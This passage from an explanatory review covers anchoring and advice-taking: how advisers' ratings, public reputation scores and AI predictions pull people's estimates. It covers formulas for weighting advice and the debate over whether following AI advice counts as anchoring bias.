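# Anchoring in advice-taking: how a trusted adviser's rating or a global reputation score shapes a person's own judgement

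## Anchors, advice and reputation scores: what they are and how their pull is measured

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgements to move towards a number they have seen or heard beforehand. For example, a woman eats at a restaurant and would give it 3 stars out of 5. Before she enters her rating, a friend mentions having given it 4.5, and she enters 3.5. At another restaurant, the number comes from a review site. She sees an average of 4.5 from several hundred strangers on the page where she enters her rating, and she again gives a higher rating than she otherwise would have.

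Psychologists call a number of this kind an anchor, and the movement of a judgement towards it the anchoring effect. Neither term implies a mistake. The friend may know the restaurant well, and several hundred diners have between them eaten far more of its meals than one visitor has, so it can be reasonable to give either number some weight. But irrelevant numbers also move people's answers, and a change from 3 to 3.5 looks the same in both cases. To judge whether the change was reasonable, we first need to know where the judgement started and how far it moved.

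Researchers have studied that question in two ways. Some gave people numbers that could not help them and compared the answers of different groups. Others gave people another person's estimate and looked at how each person revised an earlier answer.

### The wheel of fortune

Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article in *Science*, *Judgment under Uncertainty*, described the experiment that made anchoring well known. They asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of African countries in the United Nations. For each question, an experimenter spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to reach their own estimate. A group that started from 10 gave a median (middle) estimate of 25 per cent, while a group that started from 65 gave a median of 45 per cent.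 Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

The 20-point gap between the groups can't be due to information about the United Nations, because people had just watched the number come from a spinning wheel. A friend's 4.5-star rating, by contrast, might be evidence about a restaurant. The instructions also drew people's attention to the number by telling them to compare it with the answer and then start from it. A diner who glances at a star rating gets no such instructions, so the size of the effect in this experiment is a poor guide to how much the rating will affect her.

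The starting number can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman explained this the same way as the wheel result, arguing that people start from some value, here the result of the first few multiplications, and stop adjusting too soon.

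### The anchoring index

The anchoring index turns a result like the one about the United Nations into a single figure. It needs two groups, one with a high anchor and one with a low anchor:

anchoring index = (median answer of the high-anchor group − median answer of the low-anchor group) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or 0.36. For a restaurant, an experimenter could serve the same meal to a roomful of diners, telling a random half that the public average is 4.5 and the rest that it is 1.5. If the median rating were 3.6 in the high group and 3.0 in the low group, the index would be 0.6 ÷ 3.0, or 0.2. An index of 0 means both groups gave the same median answer, and an index of 1 means their medians are as far apart as the anchors.

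The index is convenient because nobody has to state an opinion before seeing the number. That suits restaurants and films, where people have often seen the score before forming an opinion. But the index describes a pair of groups, not any individual in them, and it combines the effects of the two anchors. Suppose a third group of diners, who saw no score, had a median of 3.5. The high anchor then pulled the median up by 0.1 out of a possible 1.0, a tenth of the way, while the low anchor pulled it down by 0.5 out of a possible 2.0, a quarter of the way. The index of 0.2 is an average of those two pulls, with more weight on the more distant anchor. Without the third group, nobody could tell that the low score had the stronger pull. The wheel-of-fortune medians have the same limitation, since there is no figure for people who never saw the wheel.

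The random split matters because restaurants averaging 4.5 on a real review site mostly serve better food than those averaging 1.5. Customers would rate the 4.5 restaurants higher even without seeing the scores, so dividing the gap in their ratings by the gap in scores would produce a large number that has little to do with anchoring.

### The judge and the adviser

Experiments on advice involve a second person. Sniezek and Buckley (1995) thought that studies of decision making had neglected its social side, so in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* they introduced the design that most of this research has used since. In this field, the judge is the person who must decide and the adviser is the source of the advice (Chang, 2014, *Is It Best to Have It All*). The judge alone is responsible for the outcome and may use the advice or ignore it.

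The experiment usually has three steps: the judge gives a first estimate, sees the adviser's estimate, then gives a final estimate. Häusser, Leder and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, ran it with 96 students, about half of whom had stayed awake all night. For each of 30 pairs of European cities, students guessed the flight distance, read a line such as "Advisor A estimated 500 km", and guessed again. They never met an adviser. The researchers told them that the advice came from people who had done the task earlier. This setup excluded the other parts of a conversation, such as tone of voice and reasons for the advice.

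The questions vary widely. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* lists the year the Suez Canal opened, the price of a backpack with certain features, and the weight of a person in a photograph. It also notes that researchers have recently used the same design with AI systems as advisers. Some experiments ask judges to choose between options, such as two restaurants, but measuring how far advice moves people requires numerical answers.

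### The weight of advice

Because the judge answers twice, the experimenter can follow one person's movement. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that the judge covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The woman at the restaurant would have said 3.0, but she heard 4.5 and settled on 3.5. She moved 0.5 of the 1.5 points between her own rating and the advice, so her weight of advice is 0.33. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, one who adopts it fully scores 1, and one who settles halfway scores 0.5. Häusser and colleagues give an example of settling halfway, in which a judge says 400 km, hears 500 km and ends on 450 km.

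*In human–machine trust* describes this movement as a behavioural measure of trust, finer than asking people whether or not they trust an adviser. However, the people who watched the wheel of fortune moved towards its number without any reason to trust it. A judge's movement towards a friend's rating may therefore combine trust with plain anchoring, and the formula cannot separate the two.

The formula also fails in several ordinary situations, most commonly when the judge never made a first estimate. Someone who sees a restaurant's score before forming an opinion has no earlier rating to measure from. Koehler and Beauregard (2006), in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, dealt with this by comparing groups, as anchoring researchers do. Some participants dated historical events before seeing an adviser's date, and others only afterwards. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel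 (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, made a first estimate impossible for some judges by asking for the calories in a food identified only by a letter. They gave these judges six estimates from people who knew what the food was. Instead of the weight of advice, they measured how far each judge's final answer lay from each of the six opinions, assuming that a more influential opinion lies closer. The judges who didn't know the food ended up, on average, 83 to 92 calories from each opinion. Judges who knew the food, and whose own first estimate was one of the six opinions, ended up about 27 calories from their own estimate and 95 to 106 from each of the others. Such distances rank the opinions by influence but don't give an easily read percentage, as the weight of advice does.

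The weight of advice also can't be calculated when the advice matches the first estimate. If the woman would have said 3.0 and her friend says 3.0, the formula divides by zero. Researchers usually drop such cases, which leaves a sample containing only disagreements. Yet the friend's agreement may have made her much surer of her 3.0. Near-agreement, which is common in star ratings, causes problems too. On a half-star scale, a diner who starts at 4.0 and hears 4.5 can only stay or adopt the advice, so her weight of advice can be 0 or 1 but never 0.33, even if the advice influenced her only slightly.

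Judges also overshoot. If the woman starts at 3.0, hears 4.5 and ends on 5.0, she has moved 2.0 when the advice was only 1.5 away, so her weight of advice is 1.33. Häusser and colleagues found overshooting in 236 of their 2,880 cases, about 8 per cent, and set all of them to 1 on the ground that nobody can weight advice at more than 100 per cent. This is common practice and mostly harmless, although it gives people who moved past the adviser's view the same score as people who adopted it. Movement away from the advice is harder to handle. A diner who distrusts her friend's taste and drops from 3.0 to 2.5 after hearing 4.5 gets −0.33 from the formula above. Häusser and colleagues took absolute values, which discard the sign. In their version, a judge who starts at 400 km, hears 500 km and retreats to 350 km scores 0.5, the same as one who advances to 450 km.

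An average weight can mislead even when every individual weight is sound, because it may describe hardly anyone. Three diners who all start at 3.0, hear 4.5 and move to 3.5 have an average weight of 0.33. The average is the same if two of them stay at 3.0 and the third adopts 4.5, although nobody has then moved a third of the way. Staying put was common in the calorie experiment, where judges who had made a first estimate kept it unchanged in 52.5 per cent of cases, even after seeing five other opinions.

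The anchoring index and the weight of advice agree under simple conditions. Suppose every judge gives an anchor the same weight w. Each final answer is then (1 − w) times the first estimate plus w times the anchor. Two randomly formed groups should have about the same median first estimate, so subtracting one group's median final answer from the other's leaves about w times the gap between the anchors. Dividing by that gap gives w. These conditions seldom hold in practice. Weights differ from person to person and between near and far anchors, and a judge who has already recorded an estimate may cling to it in a way that someone without one cannot. An index of 0.2 in one experiment and a weight of 0.33 in another is therefore not evidence that the second anchor was stronger.

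### Personal trust and global reputation

The friend's 4.5 and the site's 4.5 produce the same arithmetic, but they give different grounds for belief. *The influence of trust score on cooperative behavior* (Ignat, Dang and Shalin, 2019) defines reputation as a community's collective opinion of one of its members, and trust as the relation between two particular people. A global reputation score combines many people's ratings into one number that everyone sees. The paper's example is an Amazon seller's score, which averages the ratings of all buyers. Personal trust is one person's expectation of how reliable a particular other person is, so it differs from one pair to the next.

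A seller's reputation can differ from what a particular customer has reason to expect, even when every rating is honest. Ignat and colleagues mention the "playbook" strategy, in which a seller treats a few customers badly and the rest well. The few bad ratings barely lower the average, so the seller's reputation stays high, while the customers who were treated badly have good reason to expect the same again.

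*RepuLink* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2026) describes a web application that computes both a local trust score and a network-wide reputation score. People rate their dealings with one another from −5 to +5, and the software calculates a local trust score for each pair from all the ratings between them. Users can also vouch for one another, with a stated degree of confidence between 0 and 1. The software combines the ratings and vouching across the whole network into one reputation score per person. Users can look up both scores. Someone who has had three bad dealings with a popular member will see a low local score beside a high network-wide one, and both are correct. Vouching for someone who later behaves badly reduces a user's influence on other people's scores, so the network-wide score is more than an average of ratings.

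Ignat and colleagues offer a little evidence that a personal trust score carries information that a global reputation score lacks. They took records from two earlier experiments with the trust game, in which one player sends money that triples on the way and the partner decides how much to return. From each player's past moves they computed a trust score and a reputation score, which was a plain average of the share of money the player had sent so far, and checked which better predicted the next move. In the last round of the larger experiment, with 108 players, the trust score accounted for 48 per cent of the variation in what senders sent and the reputation score for 42 per cent. The trust score also did better in most other rounds, though not in all. However, its formula penalised misbehaviour and took account of a player's record over time, which a plain average does not do, so the advantage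 may come from a better formula as much as from the personal point of view.

Recommender systems produce personalised ratings, which fit neither definition. A personalised rating is a system's prediction of how much a particular user will like an item. It differs from user to user, as trust does, but it describes an item such as a film or a restaurant, and the user may have no opinion about the system that produced it.

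### An adviser's standing and an item's score

"Reputation" can mean either the adviser's standing, which is how reliable the judge thinks the adviser is, or the score of the thing being judged. When the friend says 4.5, that is the restaurant's score, and it acts as the anchor. The friend's standing comes from her record of good and bad tips. It affects how much the 4.5 influences the woman's own rating, but it is not itself an anchor.

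Häusser and colleagues showed students each adviser's standing, given as a rank, separately from the anchors, which were the adviser's estimates of distances in kilometres. Before the task, the students learned that Adviser A had come 52nd out of 100 in an earlier accuracy test and that Adviser B had come 7th. They moved their own estimates half of the way towards Adviser B's and 28 per cent of the way towards Adviser A's. Rank may not fully explain that difference, because the researchers also made Adviser B's estimates more accurate. These missed the true distance by 16 per cent on average, against 55 per cent for Adviser A's. A student who knew roughly how far Paris is from Amsterdam could have discounted the worse advice without looking at the rank. Standing can also come from an adviser's manner. Koehler and Beauregard report Sniezek and Buckley's finding that judges relied more on a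 highly confident adviser than on a less confident one.

In the formula for the weight of advice, the two kinds of reputation sit in different places. Rearranged, it reads:

final estimate = first estimate + weight × (advice − first estimate)

The advice is the score an adviser gives the item, and the adviser's standing helps to set its weight, so a low score from a respected adviser lowers a person's rating more than the same score from a less respected one. Suppose a diner would have given a restaurant 3.5 stars, but a reviewer with an excellent record gives it 2. If the diner gives that reviewer's score a weight of 0.4, her rating falls to 2.9. If the 2 stars came from a reviewer she thinks little of, with a weight of 0.1, her rating would fall only to 3.35.

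The same number can be the score of the thing being judged or a measure of an adviser's reputation. When a customer is about to rate a seller who has a 4.8 on a shopping site, the 4.8 is the score of the thing being judged, and it may pull the customer's rating towards 4.8. When that seller recommends one kettle over another, the 4.8 is the adviser's reputation, and it affects how much weight the recommendation carries. A restaurant's public average also has its own credibility, which depends on how many people contributed to it and whether the diner believes the site keeps out fake reviews. An experimenter must therefore vary the source of the advice while holding the advice fixed to measure the effect of trust, and vary the number while holding the source fixed to measure the effect of the number.

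## How much weight an adviser's rating or a public score deserves

An adviser's standing affects how far a judge moves towards the adviser's estimate. Whether the judge moves too far depends on how accurate that estimate is compared with the judge's own. For questions of fact, we can calculate how much weight the adviser's estimate deserves, and giving it more or less than that is a bias.

### Two opinions about a fact

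Suppose a student estimates the flight distance between two cities and then hears a friend's estimate. Each estimate is the true distance plus an error. Suppose also that both people are unbiased, meaning that their overestimates and underestimates cancel out over many questions, and that their errors are independent, so that one person's error gives no clue to the other's. Because each person is unbiased, the variance of their errors is their average squared error, which is smaller for a more accurate person.

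If the student gives the friend's estimate a weight w, the error in his final estimate is (1 − w) times his own error plus w times hers. Squaring this and averaging over many questions gives:

variance of final error = (1 − w)² × own variance + w² × adviser variance

There is no term for the product of the two errors because independent errors multiply to zero on average. As w rises from 0, the first part of the sum shrinks and the second part grows. The total is smallest when (1 − w) × own variance equals w × adviser variance, since at that point a slightly larger w would add as much to the second part as it takes off the first. Solving for w gives the best weight:

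w = own variance ÷ (own variance + adviser variance)

If the two people are equally accurate, w is one half, and the variance of the final error is half that of either person alone. If the friend's variance is half the student's, her rating deserves a weight of two thirds. If it is four times his, her rating still deserves a fifth, and that weight lowers his error variance by 20 per cent. We therefore can't tell whether the fitted weights in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 0.55 for a human expert and 0.65 for a company's AI, are too high or too low without knowing how accurate each source was.

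With several advisers, each opinion deserves a weight inversely proportional to its variance. A judge with five advisers who are each as accurate as he is should give his own estimate one sixth of the weight and theirs the other five sixths combined.

Errors are often not independent. The student and his friend may both picture the same misleading map. The formula then needs the covariance, which is the average product of their two errors:

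w = (own variance − covariance) ÷ (own variance + adviser variance − 2 × covariance)

When two equally accurate people make correlated errors, the best weight on the friend's estimate is still one half, but her estimate helps less. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging lowers the error variance by a quarter instead of a half. When accuracy differs, the correlation also changes the best weight. If the student's error variance is 1 and the friend's is 4, a correlation of 0.5 makes the covariance 1, and her weight falls from a fifth to zero. Her estimate then amounts to his own with extra noise added, so he learns nothing from it.

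Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel describe an estimate as the truth plus random error plus a constant bias, and averaging reduces only the random error. In their calorie experiment, a single opinion drawn from the pool missed the true calorie count by 91.2 on average, the mean of two opinions by 74.1 and the mean of six by 55.2. If the errors had been independent, unbiased and bell-shaped, the means of two and six would have missed by only about 64 and 37, so people evidently misjudged many of the same foods in the same direction. The mean of six was still much more accurate than a single opinion, but judges who saw five opinions beside their own used them poorly. Their final estimates missed by 76.2, about as much as the mean of two.

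Advisers who make the same mistakes will also agree when they are wrong. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from AI systems. The AI misled teams that started with the right answer only 1.7 per cent of the time, but more than 10 per cent of the time when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer. Showing people advice before they decide also makes their errors resemble the adviser's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports better accuracy from collecting human and AI judgements separately and then combining them.

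### Matters of taste

A restaurant has no true number of stars in the way that two cities have a true distance. A diner choosing where to eat wants to know how much she herself will enjoy the meal, and other people's ratings can miss that target in several ways. Her friend may like different food, which creates a taste gap. The friend's rating also contains noise, such as a slow waiter or a bad mood on the night. A public average has a taste gap as well, between the typical reviewer and this diner. Its noise shrinks as the number of reviewers, n, grows, but it may contain a shared bias, an error that all the reviewers have in common. Fake reviews or a habit of copying earlier ratings could cause one. In terms of variance:

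error of friend's rating = taste gap + noise

error of public average = taste gap + noise ÷ n + shared bias

The values in the table below are invented but plausible, and are in squared stars. The public average comes from 400 reviewers whose tastes are less like the diner's than her friend's are.

| Source | Taste gap | Noise | Shared bias | Total error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend, after one visit | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1.10 |
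| Friend, after three visits | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 400 reviewers | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 400 reviewers, all 0.8 stars too generous | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.64 | 1.14 |

The crowd is more accurate than a friend who has been once. The friend's taste is much closer to the diner's, but a single visit is too noisy. She is more accurate than the crowd only if her noise variance is below about 0.40, which three visits would achieve if luck were independent across visits. Her noise could also be lower than a stranger's even after one visit, because a stranger's quirks of taste count as noise in the public average, whereas most of a friend's quirks are already counted in the gap between her taste and the diner's.

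More reviewers would hardly improve the public average. Going from 400 to 40,000 would reduce the total error only from 0.5025 to about 0.5000, because the taste gap doesn't change. Adding reviewers doesn't reduce shared bias either. If every reviewer is 0.8 stars too generous, the public average becomes slightly worse than the friend's single visit. A diner who knows about the inflation can subtract it, but one who doesn't will be reassured by the large number of reviews.

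The less accurate source still deserves some weight. If the friend's taste gap is unrelated to the crowd's, the formula for two opinions gives a weight of 0.31 to the friend's single visit and 0.69 to the unbiased public average. The combination has an error variance of about 0.34, lower than that of either source alone.

*Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2026) shows experimentally how differences in taste affect a public average rating. Online participants chose between a small safe payment and two paid quizzes about celebrities and fictional characters. In some markets, one quiz was easier for everybody, while in others people under 30 did better on one quiz and people over 50 did better on the other. The 30 participants in each market entered one at a time and saw each quiz's average rating and number of ratings.

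The ratings raised earnings when one quiz suited everybody. When the best quiz depended on age, they left average earnings unchanged and shifted money towards whichever age group preferred the higher-rated quiz. Earnings rose when people saw only the ratings from their own age group. Splitting the ratings this way halves the number of raters, but that matters little when the crowd is large. In the restaurant example, going from 400 reviewers to 200 raises the noise term from 0.0025 to 0.005, which is still tiny beside a taste gap of 0.5. A personalised recommendation, predicted from age, gender, confidence and attitude to risk, raised earnings about as much. Participants knew little about the quizzes beforehand, so Bohren and colleagues warn that ratings may help less in markets where buyers have other information.

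### Estimating, predicting and reporting

The weight a number deserves also depends on what the person is using it to estimate. A fact, such as a flight distance, does not depend on anyone's opinion, and the formula for two opinions applies directly. A diner, by contrast, is predicting her own enjoyment of a restaurant. Her own guess, perhaps based on the menu, is often poor, so other people's ratings deserve a lot of weight. If her guess has an error variance of 1, the best combination gives it about 26 per cent of the weight, the 400 reviewers 51 per cent and the friend who has been once 23 per cent.

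After the meal, the diner knows how much she enjoyed it far better than her friend or 400 strangers can. Her own variance is close to zero, so the formula gives their ratings a weight close to zero. She may still be unsure whether a pleasant evening is worth 3 stars or 3.5. If that uncertainty has a variance of 0.05, a public average with an error variance of 0.50 deserves a weight of 0.09. If she would have given 3.0 and the average is 4.5, she could reasonably enter about 3.1.

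The woman in the opening example entered 3.5, which is a weight of 0.33. She would have to be unsure of her own enjoyment by about half a star to justify moving that far towards the public average, and by about three quarters of a star to justify it for her friend's single rating. That is a lot of doubt about a meal she has just eaten, so most of her movement looks like error.

She may, however, be using stars to rate how good the restaurant is in general, as some people do, rather than how much she enjoyed her meal. In that case, her one dinner is a small sample of the restaurant's cooking, and the average of 400 dinners deserves nearly all the weight. Review sites seldom make clear which kind of rating to give. To call a diner's shift toward the average a bias, researchers therefore have to specify the kind of rating, for example by asking how much she enjoyed her own meal.

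### How many reviews a score needs

A public score often comes with the number of ratings behind it, and a reader should use both. Bohren and colleagues give the standard calculation. It is Bayesian, meaning that it starts from a prior belief and updates it in proportion to the strength of the evidence. The prior here is what a buyer would expect of a product before seeing its score, such as the typical score in its category. The weight on the average rating is:

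weight = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + noise variance ÷ number of ratings)

The formula for two opinions also applies here, with the prior replacing the judge's own estimate and the crowd replacing the adviser. Suppose restaurants in a town average 3.7 stars, with a prior variance of 0.25 and a noise variance of 1 per review. A new restaurant with 4.5 stars from four reviews deserves a weight of one half on its score, so the best estimate is 4.1. An older restaurant with 4.4 stars from 400 reviews deserves a weight of 0.99, so the best estimate is about 4.4. The older restaurant is therefore probably better, despite its lower score.

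A large number of reviews can also be evidence against a product. *The Love of Large Numbers Revisited* (Heck, Seiling and Bröder, 2020) describes two phone cases in a category where the average score is about 3.7. One scores 3.1 from 150 reviews and the other 3.4 from 25. The 150 reviews make it nearly certain that the first case is worse than average, so a buyer using the Bayesian calculation would prefer the second.

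Many people choose differently. In *The Love of Large Numbers* (2017), Powell, Yu, DeWolf and Holyoak asked people to choose between pairs of products like these. People tended to prefer the product with more reviews, often even when its score was lower. Heck and colleagues used a wider range of scores and found the same tendency among 244 people. People also decided faster and more confidently when the product with more reviews had the higher score.

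Powell and colleagues called this tendency a popularity bias. Heck and colleagues warn in a footnote that the label may mislead, because following other people can be the best choice when they know more. The Bayesian calculation uses the number of reviews only to measure how precise the average is, but 150 reviews also mean that at least 150 people chose the product. If those buyers knew something that the scores leave out, a shopper could reasonably give some weight to popularity. In the experiments, however, the products were fictitious and people saw only the scores and the numbers of reviews.

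Hoffart, Olschewski and Rieskamp (2019), in *Reaching for the star ratings*, asked whether some people use the numbers in the Bayesian way. Participants chose between two hotels based on previous visitors' ratings, and the researchers fitted several strategies to each person's choices separately. People differed a great deal, which pooling everyone's choices would have hidden. The Bayesian model fitted people with better statistical skills more closely, and people used Bayesian strategies more when the hotel with the higher average had fewer ratings. When one hotel has both the higher average and more ratings, simpler strategies usually pick it too, so there is less need to weigh the average against the number of ratings. The researchers summarised their findings in a decision tree showing when people's choices follow Bayesian principles.

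### From public to personal trust

The calculations so far assume that the diner knows how accurate her friend is. With a new acquaintance she has no record, and she may have to rely on what other people think of the acquaintance's judgement. Zhang and Cohen (2008), in *Evaluating the trustworthiness of advice about seller agents in e-marketplaces*, proposed a rule for moving from other people's opinions to personal experience. They designed it for software that shops on a buyer's behalf and asks other buyers, the advisers, whether a seller is any good.

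The software gives each adviser two scores. To get a private score, it finds sellers that the buyer and the adviser have both rated as good or bad at about the same time, and counts how often the two ratings match. For a public score, it counts how often the adviser's ratings agree with the majority of all buyers. Each score is (matches + 1) ÷ (comparisons + 2), which puts a completely unknown adviser at 0.5. Trust in the adviser is then a mixture:

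trust = w × private score + (1 − w) × public score

The weight w is the number of shared comparisons divided by a required minimum, and it stays at 1 once the buyer reaches that minimum. The minimum depends on how large an error in the private score the buyer will accept, and on how confident the buyer wants to be of staying within it:

minimum = ln(2 ÷ (1 − confidence)) ÷ (2 × error²)

At 80 per cent confidence, a buyer who accepts an error of 0.2 needs 29 comparisons, and one who accepts an error of only 0.1 needs 115. With 15 comparisons, the more tolerant buyer gives the private score a weight of 0.52 and the stricter buyer gives it 0.13.

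In one of Zhang and Cohen's examples, most ratings in the marketplace are dishonest. An honest adviser has matched the buyer in all 15 comparisons, so her private score is 0.94, but her public score is only 0.04 because she disagrees with the dishonest majority. A buyer who accepts an error of 0.1 relies mostly on the public scores, and so trusts the honest adviser at 0.16 and a liar at 0.84. A buyer who accepts an error of 0.25 needs only 19 comparisons to rely on private scores alone, and with 15 already made, trusts the honest adviser at 0.75 and the liar at 0.25. Likewise, as a buyer gains experience with a seller, the buyer relies more on that experience and less on advisers' ratings, which the buyer discounts according to trust in each adviser.

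The rule is simpler than the error-minimising formula, but it ignores how reliable the public score is, so 15 comparisons get the same weight whether that score comes from 25 ratings or 25,000. It also gives the public score no weight once the buyer reaches the minimum number of comparisons, whereas the formula reduces that weight steadily but never to zero. Suppose an adviser's public score typically differs by 0.1 from how often she would match this buyer. The formula would then give the private score a weight of at least 0.38 after 15 comparisons and 0.82 after 115, while the rule would give the stricter buyer's private score weights of 0.13 and 1.

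*Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (Lizi Zhang, 2012) tested the rule in a simulated market with 20 buyers and two large sellers, one honest and one dishonest. A score of 1 meant that honest buyers who used a large seller always picked the honest one, and −1 meant that they always picked the dishonest one. The rule scored 0.99 when 6 of the 20 buyers lied constantly, and 0.84 when 14 did. When those 14 liars also opened new accounts every day, it scored −1.00. A new account has no ratings in common with the buyer, so the buyer has to rely on public information, and most of the buyers supplying that information were lying.

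### Is following advice a bias?

The benchmark helps with a dispute over whether people who follow AI advice are anchoring on it. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict whether students would pass a class, using facts such as absences and past failures. An AI system gave its own prediction for each student. The system was a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, fitted to 1,044 student records published in 2008, and it was far weaker than the AI systems people consult now.

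Rastogi and colleagues told participants that an AI was 85 per cent accurate and chose 15 practice cases that matched that figure. In the main task of the first experiment, with 47 participants, they reversed 8 of the AI's 36 predictions, and the advice was right only 58.3 per cent of the time. Participants had between 10 and 25 seconds for each case. On the reversed cases, they disagreed with the AI 48 per cent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25. The researchers concluded that time helps people adjust away from an anchor.

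In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, the economist Jason Collins (2025) objected to the label "anchoring bias". He argued that it is reasonable to rely on an adviser whom the experimenters describe as 85 per cent accurate, especially after practice cases that confirm the claim. If the description is false, the experimenters have misled the participants, whose reasoning may still be sound.

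If passing and failing are equally likely beforehand, a prediction from an adviser who is 85 per cent accurate should shift the odds to about 5.7 to 1 in its favour. People working alone in the second experiment were right 61.9 per cent of the time, so their own judgement typically justified odds of about 1.6 to 1. Someone who believed the 85 per cent figure should therefore have followed the AI unless the student's record pointed very strongly the other way. But at the AI's true accuracy in the first experiment, its prediction justified odds of only 1.4 to 1, and most people would have done slightly better to trust themselves.

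Rastogi and colleagues define anchoring bias as giving the AI's prediction more weight than Bayesian reasoning allows. But they measured how often people agreed with the AI, and agreement also rises when people have good reason to trust it. To show a bias, they would have needed to work out how much agreement the 85 per cent figure justified. In the second experiment, with 479 participants, they compared people who saw the AI's predictions with people who didn't. That comparison shows the effect of the advice, but not whether people gave it more weight than it deserved, because the group that never saw it gave it no weight at all.

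The accuracy results in the second experiment fit Collins's reading. The AI was right 60 per cent of the time. People without it scored 61.9 per cent, and the four groups with it scored between 61.0 and 61.9 per cent. People who saw the AI did worse on the cases it got wrong, but Collins points out that they did better on the cases it got right. The finding about time is harder to dismiss, since people who believed the 85 per cent figure had the same reason to follow the AI at 10 seconds as at 25. But it may not show adjustment from an anchor. Collins suggests that people may defer unless they see a clear reason not to, and more time gives them a better chance of finding one.

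Collins also argues that people rely on AI too little more often than too much. He cites a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 studies, in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. That could happen because people rejected good advice or because they accepted bad advice, so the result doesn't settle the matter. Later evidence is more direct. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode correct advice in 20.8 per cent of trials and wrong advice in 9.7 per cent. If they had followed all the advice, they would have been right at least 11 percentage points more often. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, too, teams missed useful help more often (3.9 per cent of opportunities) than the AI misled them (1.7 per cent), apart from cases where AI systems agreed on a wrong answer.

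Researchers still use the disputed label "anchoring". *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI advice in pathology, describes an average weight of advice of 0.51 as a moderate degree of anchoring. But that is almost exactly the weight a judge should give an equally accurate adviser. It would be too high for a worse adviser and too low for a better one.

Other researchers look at right and wrong advice separately. *Beyond AI advice* takes the cases where a person first disagreed with the AI and compares how often people accepted correct and incorrect recommendations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Unlike agreement alone, these measures show whether people can tell good advice from bad. But they depend on whether the advice turned out to be correct. Someone who always follows an adviser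 who is right 85 per cent of the time over-relies in 15 per cent of cases under this definition, even if nothing in those cases could have revealed the adviser's mistake.

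## How a number pulls an estimate towards it

Psychologists have proposed five processes that could move a judgement towards a number. For example, a diner who would have given her meal 3.0 stars sees a rating of 4.5 and enters 3.5. She may have started at 4.5 and adjusted down too little. The 4.5 may have reminded her of the better parts of the evening, changed how she read the star scale, or stayed in her mind as she chose a number. Or she may have taken it as a hint about the right answer.

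These accounts differ on which numbers should affect an estimate. If she took the 4.5 as a hint, a number she knew to be random should not affect her rating. If the 4.5 merely stuck in her head, an unrelated number such as the price of her coffee could have had the same effect.

### Stopping too soon

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. In *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) describe how a person decides whether the true value lies above or below the anchor, then adjusts in that direction until she reaches a value that seems reasonable. Most people find a wide range of values plausible, so they stop on the side of that range nearest the anchor.

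Suppose the diner thinks any rating from 2.5 to 3.5 is fair. She starts at the site's 4.5, adjusts down, and stops at 3.5, the first rating she thinks is fair. If the site had shown 1.5, she would have adjusted up to 2.5. Someone who remembers the meal less clearly, and thinks any rating from 2 to 4 is fair, would adjust down from 4.5 only as far as 4.

The theory predicts that people who try harder will move further from the anchor, because they are harder to satisfy. But for decades, experiments found that paying people for accuracy rarely weakened the pull of a number the experimenter supplied, and many researchers concluded that people don't adjust from such numbers at all. Epley and Gilovich, in *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), argued that people do adjust from numbers they come up with themselves. For instance, someone estimating when George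 Washington became president may think of 1776, know that the answer must be later, and count forward. When participants described their thinking, they mentioned adjusting only from numbers they had come up with themselves.

Simmons and colleagues had a simpler explanation, that payment failed because people often don't know which way to adjust. In their example, someone considers the number 500,000 and then guesses that a buffalo has 520,000 hairs, with little idea whether the truth is higher or lower. If he then learns that he will earn money for accuracy, he may worry that he went the wrong way and move back towards 500,000. In their experiments, people who were sure of the direction did move further from the anchor when they had a reason to be accurate, whether the anchor was their own or the experimenter's. A diner who has eaten the meal and knows it was worse than 4.5 is also sure of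 the direction, so she should move further from 4.5 if she cares about accuracy. A person guessing from the menu doesn't know whether 4.5 is too high, so trying harder may not help him.

Anchors that already seem plausible are a problem for the theory. Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, cite an experiment on a house with a listing price of $74,900. People first saw a price between $65,900 and $83,900, and their valuations moved towards whichever price they saw. All these prices were believable, so people started inside the plausible range and had no edge to stop at. Likewise, if the site had shown the diner 3.2, the theory would not predict her final estimate.

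Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested the theory by limiting people's time. They wrote the process as a formula:

distance moved = size of each step × number of steps completed

A person takes as many full steps as the time allows, stopping sooner if she is satisfied with the estimate. If the diner starts at 4.5 stars, moves down a quarter star every two seconds and is satisfied after four steps, she reaches 3.5 in eight seconds. If she has to answer after five seconds, she has taken only two steps and says 4.0. A deadline that interrupts the adjustment should therefore leave the estimate closer to the anchor.

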